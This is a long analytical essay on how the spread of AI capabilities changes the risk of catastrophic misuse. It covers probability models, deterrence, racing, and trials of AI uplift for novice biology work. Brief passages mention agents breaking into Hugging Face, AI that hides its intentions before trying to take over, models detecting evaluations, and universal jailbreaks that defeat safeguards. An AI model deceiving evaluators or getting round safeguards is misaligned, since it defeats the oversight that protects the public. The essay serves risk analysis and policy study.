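Developers have started to pay for some of the slower work. OpenAI says it sent maintainers 304 critical findings from GPT-6 Cyber with proposed repairs, and it is backing a $1 billion programme to subsidise access for government agencies and essential services with limited resources, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Vetted Security Teams*.

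### Will a small attack come first?

Toner, Kapoor and Narayanan all want governments to prepare before a disaster. The blogger Scott Alexander doubts that they will, but expects a warning first. In his August 2026 Astral Codex Ten post, *Open Questions On Open Weights*, he argues that the public resents even small sacrifices before a disaster and demands drastic action after the first "foreshock". His examples are the 9/11 attacks, COVID and the July incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. He would therefore save political effort for dangers where acting after a foreshock would be too late.

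Alexander doesn't think misuse of open-weight models is one of them. If criminals use these models for hacking, they may do billions of dollars of damage, and then governments will act. Biological weapons frighten him more, but he argues that AI will make attacks twice as effective before it makes them a thousand times more effective. A campaign of anthrax letters that would have killed one person will kill two, and he expects the government to panic and ban everything.

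A ban at that point couldn't recall the model the attacker used. It could still prevent something worse if greater danger comes only from newer models. But Toner worries that somebody may find a technique that suddenly makes already released models much better at hacking, and a ban on new releases wouldn't stop that.

The history of DNA screening also gives Alexander's theory mixed support. The smallpox order of 2006 led to voluntary measures within three years, but binding rules took far longer. Nobody was hurt, so he might not count the order as a foreshock. Governments also sometimes act before an attack, since the US adopted its 2026 policy without any known case of someone using synthetic DNA to build a biological weapon.

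Alexander himself gives the strongest objection. Biological attacks are so rare, and AI is advancing so fast, that AI may go from doubling an attack's effectiveness to multiplying it by a thousand before anyone attempts one. If this multiplier doubles every four months, it takes nine doublings, or three years, to go from two to about a thousand. If someone attempts an attack once every five years on average, the chance of at least one attempt in those three years is 1 − e^(−3/5), or 45%. If the multiplier doubles every two months instead, the chance is 26%.

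He replies that AI will probably make attempts more frequent as well as more deadly. With one attempt a year, the chance of a warning within three years rises to 95%. A warning helps only if investigators notice that AI was involved and governments respond in time. He adds that hacking alone will probably get people's attention. It may, but a government alarmed by hacking could spend its money on computer security and leave hospitals no better prepared for a pandemic.

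Alexander makes an exception for AI systems that try to take over, because they would hide their intentions until they were ready. A patient terrorist group might do the same, though it couldn't stop clumsier attackers from striking first.

### When no defence can be ready in time

Toner acknowledges that preparation may not be enough. She writes that she doesn't "particularly like our chances" if several new threats arrive within a few years, along with economic and political turmoil. Bernardi and colleagues concede that adaptation may come too late when the damage is permanent.

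A pandemic is a hard case because vaccines are slow. Even the COVID vaccine rollout, the fastest in history, left low-income countries waiting more than two years for adequate coverage. If protecting everyone takes five years and the buffer lasts six months, 90% of the work remains when the capability spreads. This is why IFP treats screening as a way to gain time. Screening has to reach a few hundred suppliers, plus the makers of short fragments and benchtop machines, rather than the billions of people who need a vaccine. So a defence may be ready in time even if a vaccine isn't, as long as the attacker needs something a supplier can refuse to sell.

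Bostrom's imaginary bomb made of glass, metal and a battery has no such ingredient, and vaccination can't protect a city from it. If the design became public, preparation would achieve very little. A short delay wouldn't achieve much either. Suppose a disaster has a 2% chance of happening each year after the capability spreads, and a defence will be ready ten years from now. The total risk is about 18% if the capability spreads today, and about 17% if it spreads a year from now.

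In a case like this, the supporters of lasting restriction are right about what safety would require. Toner's objection that such restriction becomes steadily more invasive and less effective would still hold, but she would have no better remedy to offer. If only one developer had the capability, that developer could keep it secret, and Toner's argument gives no reason not to. Restriction becomes difficult once others can build the same thing, because it would then have to cover all of them until a defence was ready.

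## When the number of holders determines the risk

If every holder poses the same risk p, the total risk from n holders is P = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, which rises quickly as a capability spreads. This formula assumes four things: holders fail independently, each holder's risk stays the same as others join, each new holder gains an ability they lacked before, and one failure is enough to cause the whole harm. Any of these assumptions can be false, in which case the number of holders may be a poor guide to the risk.

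### Failures with a shared cause

Suppose 1,000 holders each have a 1% chance of letting criminals steal a dangerous model this year, and one theft is enough for a disaster. If they fail independently, the chance that all of them avoid a theft is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.004%, so a disaster is almost certain. Now suppose the whole 1% comes from one flaw in a security program they all use. Criminals then steal from every holder or from none, depending on whether they find the flaw, so the chance of a disaster is 1% however many holders there are.

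This is a common-cause failure. A shared cause makes backups less reliable, as with the hospital's three models. But when a single failure is enough for a disaster, a shared cause lowers the total risk, because the failures happen in the same year instead of being spread over many years.

The expected number of thefts is ten in both cases, so a shared cause doesn't reduce expected harm when harm adds up across failures. It also does little to lower the chance of at least one theft unless it accounts for nearly all of each holder's risk. If 99% of each holder's risk came from the shared flaw and 1% from independent causes, such as a dishonest employee, that chance would be about 10%, compared with 1% if all the risk were shared. If half came from each, it would be over 99%.

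A universal jailbreak is a common cause of this kind, because it would get all of a service's customers past its safeguards at once. Suppose a service has 10,000 customers, each with an independent 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a catastrophe this year if the safeguards failed. The chance that at least one of them would cause a catastrophe after such a failure is about 63%. If there is a 5% chance that somebody publishes a universal jailbreak in January, the total risk is 5% of 63%, or about 3.2%. Halving the number of customers would lower it to 2.0%, and halving the chance of a jailbreak would lower it to 1.6%. The risk can't exceed 5% however many customers the company adds, provided the safeguards hold the rest of the time.

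### Uncertainty and differences between holders

Nobody knows p, and that also affects the total. Suppose people's best estimate of p, averaged over all the values they think possible, is m. One might expect that putting m into the formula gives the right answer, but it gives a figure that is too high if the uncertainty is shared, meaning that p is high for every holder or low for every holder. This follows from Jensen's inequality, a general result about averages and curves:

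1. Let S(p) = (1 − p)ⁿ, the chance that all n holders get through the year if each poses a risk of p.
2. Plotted against p, S falls steeply at first and then flattens out. A curve with this shape never dips below any of its tangents, the straight lines that touch it at one point.
3. Draw the tangent at p = m and call its slope b. Then S(p) is at least S(m) + b(p − m) for every possible value of p.
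4. Average both sides over the possible values of p. The term b(p − m) averages to zero, because m is the average of p. So the average of S(p) is at least S(m).

The chance that everyone gets through the year is therefore at least as high as the formula with m gives. With a single holder, S is a straight line, so the uncertainty makes no difference.

Differences between independent holders have the opposite effect. This time the proof uses the inequality of arithmetic and geometric means, by which numbers with a fixed average have their largest product when they are all equal:

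1. Take two holders whose average risk is c, one at c + d and the other at c − d. The chance that both get through is (1 − c − d)(1 − c + d), which equals (1 − c)² − d². If both were at c, it would be (1 − c)², so the difference between them costs d².
2. In a larger group with average risk m, unequal risks mean that somebody is above m and somebody else is below it. Move these two towards each other by equal amounts until one of them reaches m. The group's average stays the same, and by step 1 the chance that everyone gets through doesn't fall.
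3. Repeat until everybody is at m. No step lowers the chance that everyone gets through, so for a given average, equal holders pose the lowest total risk.

Here is how much the two effects matter for 1,000 holders whose average risk is 0.01%.

| How the risk is distributed | Chance of at least one catastrophe in a year |
|---|---|
| One holder has a 10% risk and the others have none | 10.0% |
| Every holder has a 0.01% risk | 9.5% |
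| Even odds that every holder has a 0.02% risk or none | 9.1% |
| A 10% chance that every holder has a 0.1% risk, otherwise none | 6.3% |
| A 1% chance that every holder has a 1% risk, otherwise none | 1.0% |
| A 0.01% chance that all holders fail together | 0.01% |

The expected number of catastrophes is 0.1 in every row, but they happen together more often further down the table. When all the risk comes from one dangerous holder, two catastrophes never happen together. The calculation is the same whether or not the developer knows who that holder is, as long as discovering one dangerous holder would be no reason to suspect the others.

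Uncertainty about p can still raise the estimated total risk. The inequality compares cases with the same average p, and considering worse possibilities usually raises that average. If someone who was sure that p was 0.01% decides there is a 10% chance that it's really 0.1%, their estimate of the total risk rises from 9.5% to about 15%.

Shared uncertainty also makes a year without a catastrophe more informative. If p is a known constant, such a year is no evidence about the next one. In the fourth row of the table, however, there is a 10% chance that everyone poses a 0.1% risk. If everyone does, the chance of getting through the first year without a catastrophe is only 37%. After such a year, the 10% therefore falls to about 4%, and the estimated risk for the second year falls from 6.3% to 2.5%. Supporters of restriction who add up the same annual risk year after year are assuming that they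 already know that risk.

### Nuclear weapons and deterrence

A holder's risk can also depend on who else has the capability. Doubling the number of holders lowers the total risk only if each holder's risk falls by more than about half. If each holder poses a 1% risk, going from five holders to ten raises the total from 4.9% to 9.6%. But if the newcomers made everyone more cautious and each holder's risk fell to 0.4%, the total would be 3.9%.

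The political scientist Kenneth Waltz (1981), in *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons*, claimed that nuclear weapons work roughly this way. He argues that the weapons change how governments behave. This is his reply to the popular view, a form of weakest-link reasoning, that every new nuclear state adds a chance of war, especially if its government is unstable. A government that expects to win a conventional war may think it will lose little, but few prizes are worth losing its own cities. Waltz expects this to restrain even rulers with a reputation for being irrational, and notes that Idi Amin stopped goading Britain once British troops might come.

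Waltz preferred a gradual spread of nuclear weapons to a rapid spread or none. He also thought that a small nuclear state's use of its weapons would be a tragedy for its region but wouldn't draw in the superpowers. He therefore rejected another premise of the weakest-link argument, that one failure is enough to cause a global catastrophe.

Scott Sagan's *More Will Be Worse*, a reply to Waltz, objects that the organisations that control nuclear weapons often fail to act in their state's interest. Stable deterrence requires that a state with the bomb not attack a rival that is still building one, that both sides have weapons that could survive a first strike, and that nobody set one off by accident or without permission. Sagan argues that armed forces may not meet these requirements, partly because officers are trained to plan for decisive attacks and tend to think that war with a growing rival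 is better now than later. He expects the problem to be worse where civilians have little control over the army.

A blogger at Arms Control Wonk (2009) wrote in *Kenneth Waltz* that this debate is unfair to Waltz, because he has to be right every time while Sagan has to be right only once. The absence of nuclear war since 1945 doesn't settle the debate. If the chance of nuclear war were 1% each year, there would still be about a 47% chance of getting through 75 years without one.

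Bueno de Mesquita and Riker (1982), in *An Assessment of the Merits of Selective Nuclear Proliferation*, reach a conclusion between the two. They assume that a conflict may become nuclear if only one side has nuclear weapons, but probably won't if both do, because each fears retaliation. As more countries get nuclear weapons, the chance that a conflict between two countries becomes nuclear first rises and then falls to zero.

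Counting pairs of countries shows why. A pair is dangerous when only one of the two countries has nuclear weapons. In a group of ten countries, one nuclear state creates nine dangerous pairs, five create 25, nine create nine, and ten create none. If all pairs are equally likely to fight, the danger peaks when half the countries are armed. In a world of about 190 countries, that would be around the 95th nuclear state, so in this model each of the next several dozen would increase the danger, as the popular view holds.

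The risk falls to zero only if deterrence never fails. Ten armed countries make 45 pairs, and if each pair had a 0.1% chance of nuclear war each year, the yearly chance of at least one war would be about 4.4%. The model is more useful for a single rivalry. If a country's enemy already has the bomb, arming that country removes a dangerous pair, though it creates new ones if the country also has hostile neighbours that are unarmed.

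### Why deterrence doesn't carry over to most misuse

Waltz distinguishes deterrence from defence. A strong defence discourages attackers because they expect to fail, whereas deterrence discourages them because they expect punishment afterwards. Put simply, a threat of punishment works on someone who is weighing up an attack only if:

chance of being identified × loss from punishment > gain from the attack

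Governments are easy to threaten because, as Waltz says, rulers want a country they can go on ruling. But someone who plans to die in the attack has almost nothing left to lose, so even certain identification won't deter them.

Spreading a capability more widely can weaken deterrence, because attackers are harder to deter when they are unlikely to be identified. Waltz thought no leader would risk an anonymous nuclear strike, since the state responsible couldn't be sure of staying hidden. That is plausible when there are fewer than ten suspects. If a million people can design a pathogen, knowing that the attacker had the ability hardly narrows the search, and people may not notice the outbreak until weeks after the release.

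A nuclear state can retaliate with the weapon it has acquired, but a hospital can't use a model that writes exploits to punish a hacker in another country, and nobody would answer an engineered virus with another one. New holders like the hospital may strengthen defence, but they don't add a threat of retaliation. Deterrence still has some value against governments and people who fear prison, including most ransomware gangs. The hardest attackers to deter are those who want mass death and don't care what happens to them, and they matter most to the weakest-link argument.

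### Racing and imitation

Additional holders can also make each other more dangerous. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams racing to build the first powerful AI and calculates how much safety each would give up to win.

Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. If e is 1, the team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

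In the simplest version nobody knows anyone's capability, not even their own. If a team cuts its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning instead of losing is worth s × e, so the expected gain is εse/μ. The cost is a greater chance of disaster, but this matters only if the team wins, which happens with probability 1/n, so the expected cost is ε/n. Teams stop cutting when the two are equal:

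s = μ/(en)

If this value is above 1, teams choose complete safety. Otherwise, each team chooses less safety as the number of teams grows, because its own carelessness is less likely to matter.

The table gives the chance of a disaster, calculated from the paper's formulas with e set to 0.5. When μ is low, cutting corners can easily decide the race, and when it is high, skill usually does.

| What each team knows | μ | Two teams | Five teams |
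|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 1 | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 1 | 56% | 72% |
| Everyone's capability | 1 | 42% | 67% |
| Only its own capability | 6 | 2.1% | 0.5% |
| Everyone's capability | 6 | 8.1% | 19% |

In the fourth row, extra teams make the race safer. When teams know only their own capability, the weak teams take the risks, and a weak team is less likely to win when it has more competitors.

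Only the winner can cause a disaster in this model, so adding teams raises the risk only by making them less careful. The model is about accidents, but companies that sell access to AI face a similar temptation to weaken safeguards against misuse. Amodei, for example, complains that a competitor can save money by leaving out classifiers. If competition leads every company to weaken its safeguards, the per-holder risk rises across all their customers, including those who joined years earlier.

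Imitation could raise the risk after an attack. Suppose we would expect 0.1 attacks this year without imitation, and each attack, including the copies, inspires 0.5 more on average. The expected number doubles to 0.2, but the chance of *at least one* attack doesn't change, because the first attacker had no one to copy. Imitation of successful attacks therefore matters when harm adds up across attacks, and much less when the first success is already a catastrophe. Even then, failed or small attacks can add to the risk by inspiring someone to attempt the first large one.

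### When extra guards reduce security

Even adding people to improve security can reduce it. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, experts urged the US Congress to put more guards at nuclear facilities. Sagan's *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004) warns that more guards could make the facilities less secure.

Sagan uses aircraft engines to illustrate one danger, in a passage reproduced in Farnam Street's *An Introduction to the Mental Model of Redundancy (with examples)*. A spare engine can keep a plane in the air, but it can also catch fire and destroy the others. He assumes that 40% of engine failures are catastrophic in this way. If each engine also has a 10% chance of failing, a figure chosen here for easy arithmetic, a plane with one engine crashes 10% of the time. The crash risk falls to 8.2% with two engines, but rises to 11.5% with three and 15.1% with four. Boeing made a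 similar calculation, with far more reliable engines, when it chose two for the 777.

An insider who helps the terrorists is the guards' equivalent of an engine fire. Bunn and Sagan, in *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats*, report that insiders carried out or assisted every theft of nuclear material whose circumstances are known. This supports counting a trusted organisation's employees as holders, but it doesn't show how many of them are dangerous, since nearly all may be honest even if every theft involved an insider.

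Sagan also writes that guards may slack off because they assume that colleagues will do the work. Likewise, if 200 companies can find the same flaw in a shared program, each may assume that another has reported it. Sagan adds that people who feel safer may take more risks. He writes that child-resistant caps on aspirin bottles led to more poisonings because parents left the bottles out of the medicine cabinet.

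How much this matters depends on numbers that nobody had measured. *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job* (Bunn, 2004) describes Sagan's example, in which a lone guard is 75% effective and each extra guard takes 15 percentage points off everyone's effectiveness. Security then peaks at about 84% with two guards and falls to zero with six. But if each extra guard multiplies everyone's effectiveness by 0.85, six guards are about 91% effective, and with a factor of 0.95 they are over 99% effective. Bunn finds the multiplying version more plausible, because many facilities already employ large guard forces, and suggests using mock attacks to collect data.

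He adds that a larger force can guard against its own members. With enough people, a facility can require two to be present for any critical task, so no insider can act alone. An AI developer could do the same by giving its most dangerous capabilities only to organisations that require a second employee to approve each use. In such an organisation, 25 users might pose less risk than 25 people working alone.

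Ghaffarzadegan's *How a System Backfires* simulated Sagan's three mechanisms on a computer and found that insiders could make extra guards counterproductive. Slacking made this worse. Overconfidence did no harm by itself but left the facility more exposed to insiders. The simulated facility kept hiring guards without increasing its capacity to supervise them, so infiltration became easier as the force grew. A developer that goes from 50 approved partners to 5,000 with the same number of reviewers would have a similar problem. Its risk per holder would rise with the number of holders, even if the new applicants were as honest as the old ones.

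### People who already have an equivalent tool

The formula counts all of a newcomer's risk as added risk, but somebody who can already do the same damage with another tool isn't really a new holder. For them, a release adds only the difference between the risk they pose with it and the risk they posed before. Suppose 10,000 people each have a 0.001% chance of causing a catastrophe this year with existing tools, and a new model raises each person's chance to 0.0011%. The total risk rises from 9.5% to 10.4%, so the release adds 0.9 percentage points.

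This difference is the marginal risk that was at issue when the government cut off Fable 5. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) describes a high-level consensus that people should judge open-weight releases this way, by comparing them with closed models and other existing technologies. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, developed a method for doing it, which *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024) sets out in six steps. For criminals who might use a downloadable model to break into hospitals, an assessor would:

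1. specify the threat, including who would attack and how;
2. estimate the risk from the tools criminals already have;
3. examine how well hospitals' existing defences work;
4. look for evidence of how much the new model adds;
5. judge how hard it would be to defend against that addition;
6. state the assumptions and the remaining uncertainty.

Kapoor and colleagues examined earlier studies of misuse, including cyberattacks and biological weapons, and found too little evidence to determine the marginal risk. Some disagreements arose because researchers had covered different steps and made different assumptions. A study showing that a model can explain how to culture a virus, for example, doesn't show that the model adds anything to what a textbook explains. But this lack of evidence doesn't mean the marginal risk is low, and models have become far more capable since 2024.

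The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) accepts the comparison with existing tools but warns that a single test at release can't determine how much harm will follow, partly because others can retrain the model. It cites DeepSeek-R1 to show that better reasoning makes misuse more practical if a model is still easy to jailbreak. Tests before release are also getting harder to trust, because advanced models increasingly detect when they are being tested. The framework therefore recommends setting out in advance what would trigger a new comparison.

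Another problem is that the baseline changes every time somebody releases a model. If each of ten releases raises the per-holder risk by 10% over the previous one, each increase looks minor, but together they multiply the risk by 2.6. If two companies publish equally dangerous models in the same week, each can truthfully say that its own adds nothing to what the other has made available, even though the risk would have been lower if neither had published. Marginal risk is the right measure for one company deciding alone, but a government that can influence all the companies should also compare the outcome with one in which they all hold back.

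An existing tool is equivalent only if the person can use it. A closed model may have the same abilities as an open one, but a terrorist can't use it as a substitute if it refuses their requests.

### When one failure isn't the whole harm

The formula fits a pandemic pathogen because a second release of the same germ would add comparatively little to the harm from the first. Harm from AI-generated intimate imagery is additive, like harm from online fraud. Someone can use an image model to turn an ordinary photograph of a classmate or colleague into a fake nude, and each image harms the person in it just as much, however many victims there were before.

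Suppose a million people use an image model, one in 1,000 of them makes such images, and each of those people makes 20, for a total of 20,000. If the developer halves the number of users at random, that should prevent about 10,000 images. The chance that *at least one* image exists stays at practically 100%, so anyone who looked only at P would wrongly conclude that the restriction had achieved nothing.

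Halving the number of users could do almost nothing to reduce the risk from a pathogen, as in the earlier example with 100,000 holders. A filter's value also depends on the type of harm. One that stops 90% of requests would prevent most of the harm from intimate imagery, provided people didn't try again. But if users would otherwise release ten pathogens a year on average, the same filter would still leave about a 63% chance of a pandemic that year.

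The number of holders can also be a poor guide to additive harm, because some people do far more of it than others. If one of the 1,000 abusers in the example made 10,000 images instead of 20, he would have produced a third of the total. A company that noticed his first few images and closed his account could prevent nearly all of that harm. It couldn't do that if he ran an open-weight model on his own computer.

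### A checklist for using the formula

The number of holders is a good guide to the chance of a disaster when:

- one success causes most of the harm;
- most of the risk comes from holders' separate choices and mistakes, and not from a fault they share;
- there is enough evidence about p to rule out its being close to zero for everyone;
- doubling the number of holders doesn't cut each one's risk by half or more, whether through deterrence or through better defences;
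- newcomers can't already do the same damage with another tool.

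## How many people would attempt mass harm, and how many could succeed

The calculations so far have used invented values for the per-holder risk p. Nobody can measure it directly, because no individual or terrorist group has ever killed millions of people. But one can split it into three factors and look for evidence about each:

p = w × a × s

Here w is the share of holders who want to cause mass harm, a is the share of those people who try in a given year, and s is the share of attempts that succeed. If one holder in a million wants mass harm, 1% of those try each year, and one attempt in 1,000 succeeds, p is 1 in 100 billion.

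AI mainly affects s, because it can supply skills that an attacker lacks. It may also raise a, since few people attempt a plan that looks hopeless. It probably affects w least, though a chatbot that encourages a disturbed user's fantasies could raise it a little. The effect on s depends on what the person could already do, as Qi Haotian points out in his reply to Kyle Chan's Brookings Institution essay *AI risks from non-state actors*. For example, a novice may gain a lot from a model that is no help to a virologist.

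### The historical record

Terrorists have rarely used biological agents. *Bioterrorism* (Tin, Sabeti and Ciottone, 2022) counts 33 such attacks worldwide between 1970 and 2019 in the Global Terrorism Database. The attacks killed nine people and injured 806. Most of the injured were in Oregon, where members of a religious commune gave 751 people salmonella in 1984 without killing anyone.

Chemical attacks have been more common. By November 2016, the analysis firm IHS had counted at least 52 by Islamic State in Iraq and Syria, so some groups keep trying.

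Few groups that have attempted mass harm had as many resources as Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult behind the Tokyo subway attack. In the early 1990s it had about 10,000 followers in Japan, several trained scientists and, by some estimates, assets of around a billion dollars. Its sarin killed eight people in the city of Matsumoto in 1994 and 14 in the Tokyo attack. The cult also tried several times to kill people with biological agents, but as far as anyone knows, those attempts killed no one.

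The anthrax letters of 2001 infected 22 people and killed five. The FBI concluded that Bruce Ivins, who worked on anthrax vaccines at an army laboratory, had sent them alone. He died by suicide in 2008, before prosecutors could charge him. A National Research Council panel later found that the scientific evidence alone couldn't establish where the anthrax came from, so the case against him also depends on other evidence. If the FBI was right, one expert with access to a laboratory killed more people with biological weapons than the wealthy cult Aum Shinrikyo did.

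### Why sceptics find the record reassuring

The political scientist John Mueller thinks people exaggerate the danger of nuclear terrorism because they forget how many things have to go right for the attacker. In *Atomic Obsession* (2010), he lists 20 hurdles that terrorists would have to clear to set off a nuclear bomb. If they had an even chance of clearing each one, they would succeed about once in a million attempts. If the chance were one in three, they would succeed less than once in three billion attempts.

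The psychologist Steven Pinker doubts that one person could do so much damage. In *Enlightenment Now* (2018) he draws on the writer Kevin Kelly, who argues that the more powerful a technology becomes, the more people it takes to use it. A plotter who needs a team has to find several people willing to commit mass murder, and any of them might reveal the plot.

Scott Alexander of Astral Codex Ten points out that the median attack by a non-state group on Wikipedia's list of bioterrorism killed nobody, and that the list leaves out people the police caught before they released anything. He adds that most of the classic agents, such as anthrax and ricin, don't scale up to kill large populations.

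These are good reasons to think that s has been very low, but weaker reasons to think it will stay low if AI can do skilled work. In Mueller's multiplication, small gains at each hurdle compound. If better tools raised the chance of clearing each of the 20 hurdles from 50% to 60%, the chance of clearing them all would be 38 times as high. An attacker who can ask a model for help also needs fewer accomplices, so fewer people might report him. The median is a poor guide to the worst case, which is what matters when one success is enough for a catastrophe.

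Supporters of restriction also reply that even a low rate of attempts matters when many people have the capability, since one person in a million is 100 people among 100 million holders. The historical record also comes from decades when, as Amodei argued, people with the motive rarely had the ability.

The historical record gives a low estimate of how often people would attack if they had the means. The world's population averaged between five and six billion over those 50 years, so 33 attacks is about one a year for every eight or nine billion people. At that rate, 100 million holders would make one attempt about every 85 years.

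The estimate is much higher if it is based on airline pilots, who all have the means to kill a planeload of people. Investigators concluded that two pilots deliberately crashed passenger flights in the 2010s, one in Namibia in 2013 and one in the French Alps in 2015, killing 183 people, including the pilots. With roughly 300,000 airline pilots worldwide, that is about one crash a year for every 1.5 million pilots, more than 5,000 times the rate for biological attacks. Pilots also have to pass regular medical checks, so the rate among unscreened people could be higher still. But crashing a plane takes minutes while making a biological weapon takes months, and a pilot who wants to die with his passengers may not want to start a pandemic. The true rate for people with a dangerous AI capability is probably between these two rates, which is a very wide range.

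AI companies can't easily narrow this uncertainty, even though they can read what users ask. In September 2026, Anthropic described five cases from that year in which researchers had used Claude for biological work that could help develop weapons, according to Fox Business' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to use AI for biological weapons*. The company banned the accounts, but it couldn't tell whether the research was legitimate, because the same work can lead to vaccines, Volz reported in *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*. If a company can't determine intent in the five cases it chose to publish, it can't count how many of its users want mass harm.

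### Does AI help novices in the laboratory?

The best evidence on s in biology comes from a randomised trial in Massachusetts. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people with almost no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. About half had only the internet, while the rest also had large language models (LLMs) from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers switched off.

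For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked alone in a real laboratory on five tasks that resemble the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The virus was harmless. Nobody taught them the techniques or told them which materials to use. Three of the tasks formed the core sequence, and the study mainly measured how many participants completed all three.

Four of the 77 participants with AI did, or 5.2%, compared with five of the 76 without it, or 6.6%. A difference that small could easily be due to chance. The group with AI did better on four of the five individual tasks, most clearly in keeping human cells alive, where 69% succeeded with AI and 55% without it. Combining the results from all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. So AI may have slightly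 lowered people's chances, left them unchanged, or more than doubled them.

The trial was too small to detect anything but a large effect, so its result doesn't rule out that AI helped. Its designers had expected about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group to finish the core sequence. Because so few finished in either group, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. The result does make a fivefold improvement from those models look unlikely.

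The trial also left out several things a real attacker would have to do. Participants had a fully equipped laboratory, didn't have to obtain materials in secret, and did the tasks separately instead of carrying one project through from start to finish. So even the roughly 5% who completed the core sequence did not show that they could make a weapon.

The models helped participants little, even though models do well on written tests. METR (2026) notes that by early 2025 OpenAI's o3 had outscored 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities. One popular explanation for this gap is tacit knowledge, meaning skill that people can learn only by doing. The participants' opinions fit this explanation. Both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful source, and those with access to AI lost confidence in the AI as the weeks went by.

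Another explanation is that the models gave bad advice. Joe Torres, one of the trial's senior authors, said the models would often "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong", according to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, tested this explanation by reading through the chat transcripts and laboratory notebooks. They focused on a task that required participants to choose the right pieces of DNA before joining them. The original analysis counted 56 people in the AI group as having chosen correctly. But many had ordered several pieces, including wrong ones, and only 29 went on to use the right pieces and the right method in their last attempt. Twelve of these 29 (41%) succeeded.

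If all 60 people who got as far as ordering materials had received good advice and succeeded at the same rate as those who did receive it, about 25 would have completed the task instead of 12. This estimate is probably too high, since people who spot bad advice may also be better with their hands. It also covers only one of the three tasks. Still, developers can fix bad advice more easily than poor manual skills, and Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of the same mistakes.

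Other scientists at SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks and took part in the reanalysis, think people rely too much on tacit knowledge as a barrier. In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026) argue that the simplest route to misuse takes only basic laboratory skills. The trial gives them some support, because more than half of the novices without AI kept cells alive, a task the researchers had expected to be hard to learn without a teacher. But hardly anyone completed the whole sequence, which counts against the paper's argument.

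AI helps novices much more when the work is on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), access to models raised novices' accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. The exception was a test that asked for long answers about virology, on which novices scored about the same with or without models. Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026) reviewed this research in September in *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* and also concluded that AI does help, but mostly with digital work. They warn against comparing figures from different studies directly, because some measure written answers and others measure laboratory work.

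### Newer models and more skilled users

No one has published a laboratory trial of this size with 2026 models. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) describes a small study that the AI developer Reflection ran before releasing its model Beam. The study compared how well Beam and an existing model, Kimi K3, helped novices plan how to reconstruct a virus. Nobody carried out the plans, and the result wasn't statistically significant. Reflection says it has begun laboratory trials for more capable models.

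The evidence about newer models comes mainly from developers' own tests. In 2024, studies of planning found no significant benefit from AI. In 2025, participants in a controlled trial did 2.53 times as well with Claude Opus 4 and 1.70 times as well with the smaller Sonnet 4, according to *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026). (CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear.) Amodei presumably based his estimate of a doubling or tripling partly on these results.

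Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó una IA para biología que responde más consultas de riesgo* (2026) reports that OpenAI rates GPT-Rosalind-6, its model for biologists, as "High" for biological and chemical risk, one level below "Critical". On a test of dangerous biological knowledge, the model scored 78% when OpenAI counted refusals as wrong answers and 85% when it counted them as right, a rough way to include knowledge that the refusals may hide. OpenAI treats 80% as a sign of High capability. It warns that such tests don't fully measure the ability to cause harm, and it gives the model only to approved organisations.

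Anthropic decided that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not reached CB-2, its threshold for help with novel biological weapons. In one test, teams of experts used the model to work on difficult biological problems. Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' reports without the model would take 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for reports made with Claude Opus 5.5. But no report has scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, according to the passages Mowshowitz quotes in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*. He agrees with the decision but complains that Anthropic doesn't explain what result would have changed it.

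That is a fair complaint, because developers choose the tests, grade them and decide what counts as dangerous, and they can sell a model more widely if they find it safe. But both companies have reported results that made their models look more dangerous, which they'd have little reason to invent.

The Anthropic exercise also suggests that most attackers may not be novices. Chan and colleagues think that people with some university training in biology could benefit more than beginners, because they ask better questions and notice mistakes. Organised groups can divide the work among people with different skills. An insider like Ivins already has practical skills and access to a laboratory, and may need only a little advice in an unfamiliar area. There are far fewer such people than novices, but each of their attempts is more likely to succeed.

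Laboratory skill may also matter less if machines can do the work. Chan and colleagues describe experiments in which an AI model wrote instructions that a laboratory robot followed to assemble DNA correctly. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes a test in OpenAI's safety report of how much of a simulated laboratory workflow GPT-6.2 can complete by itself. The test used harmless organisms and no real equipment. Few novices own a laboratory robot, but such automation could make the 2025 trial's results out of date faster than better chatbots would.

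### New attackers or faster ones?

Many people already attack computer systems every day, so the question is whether AI is adding to their number or making existing attackers more productive.

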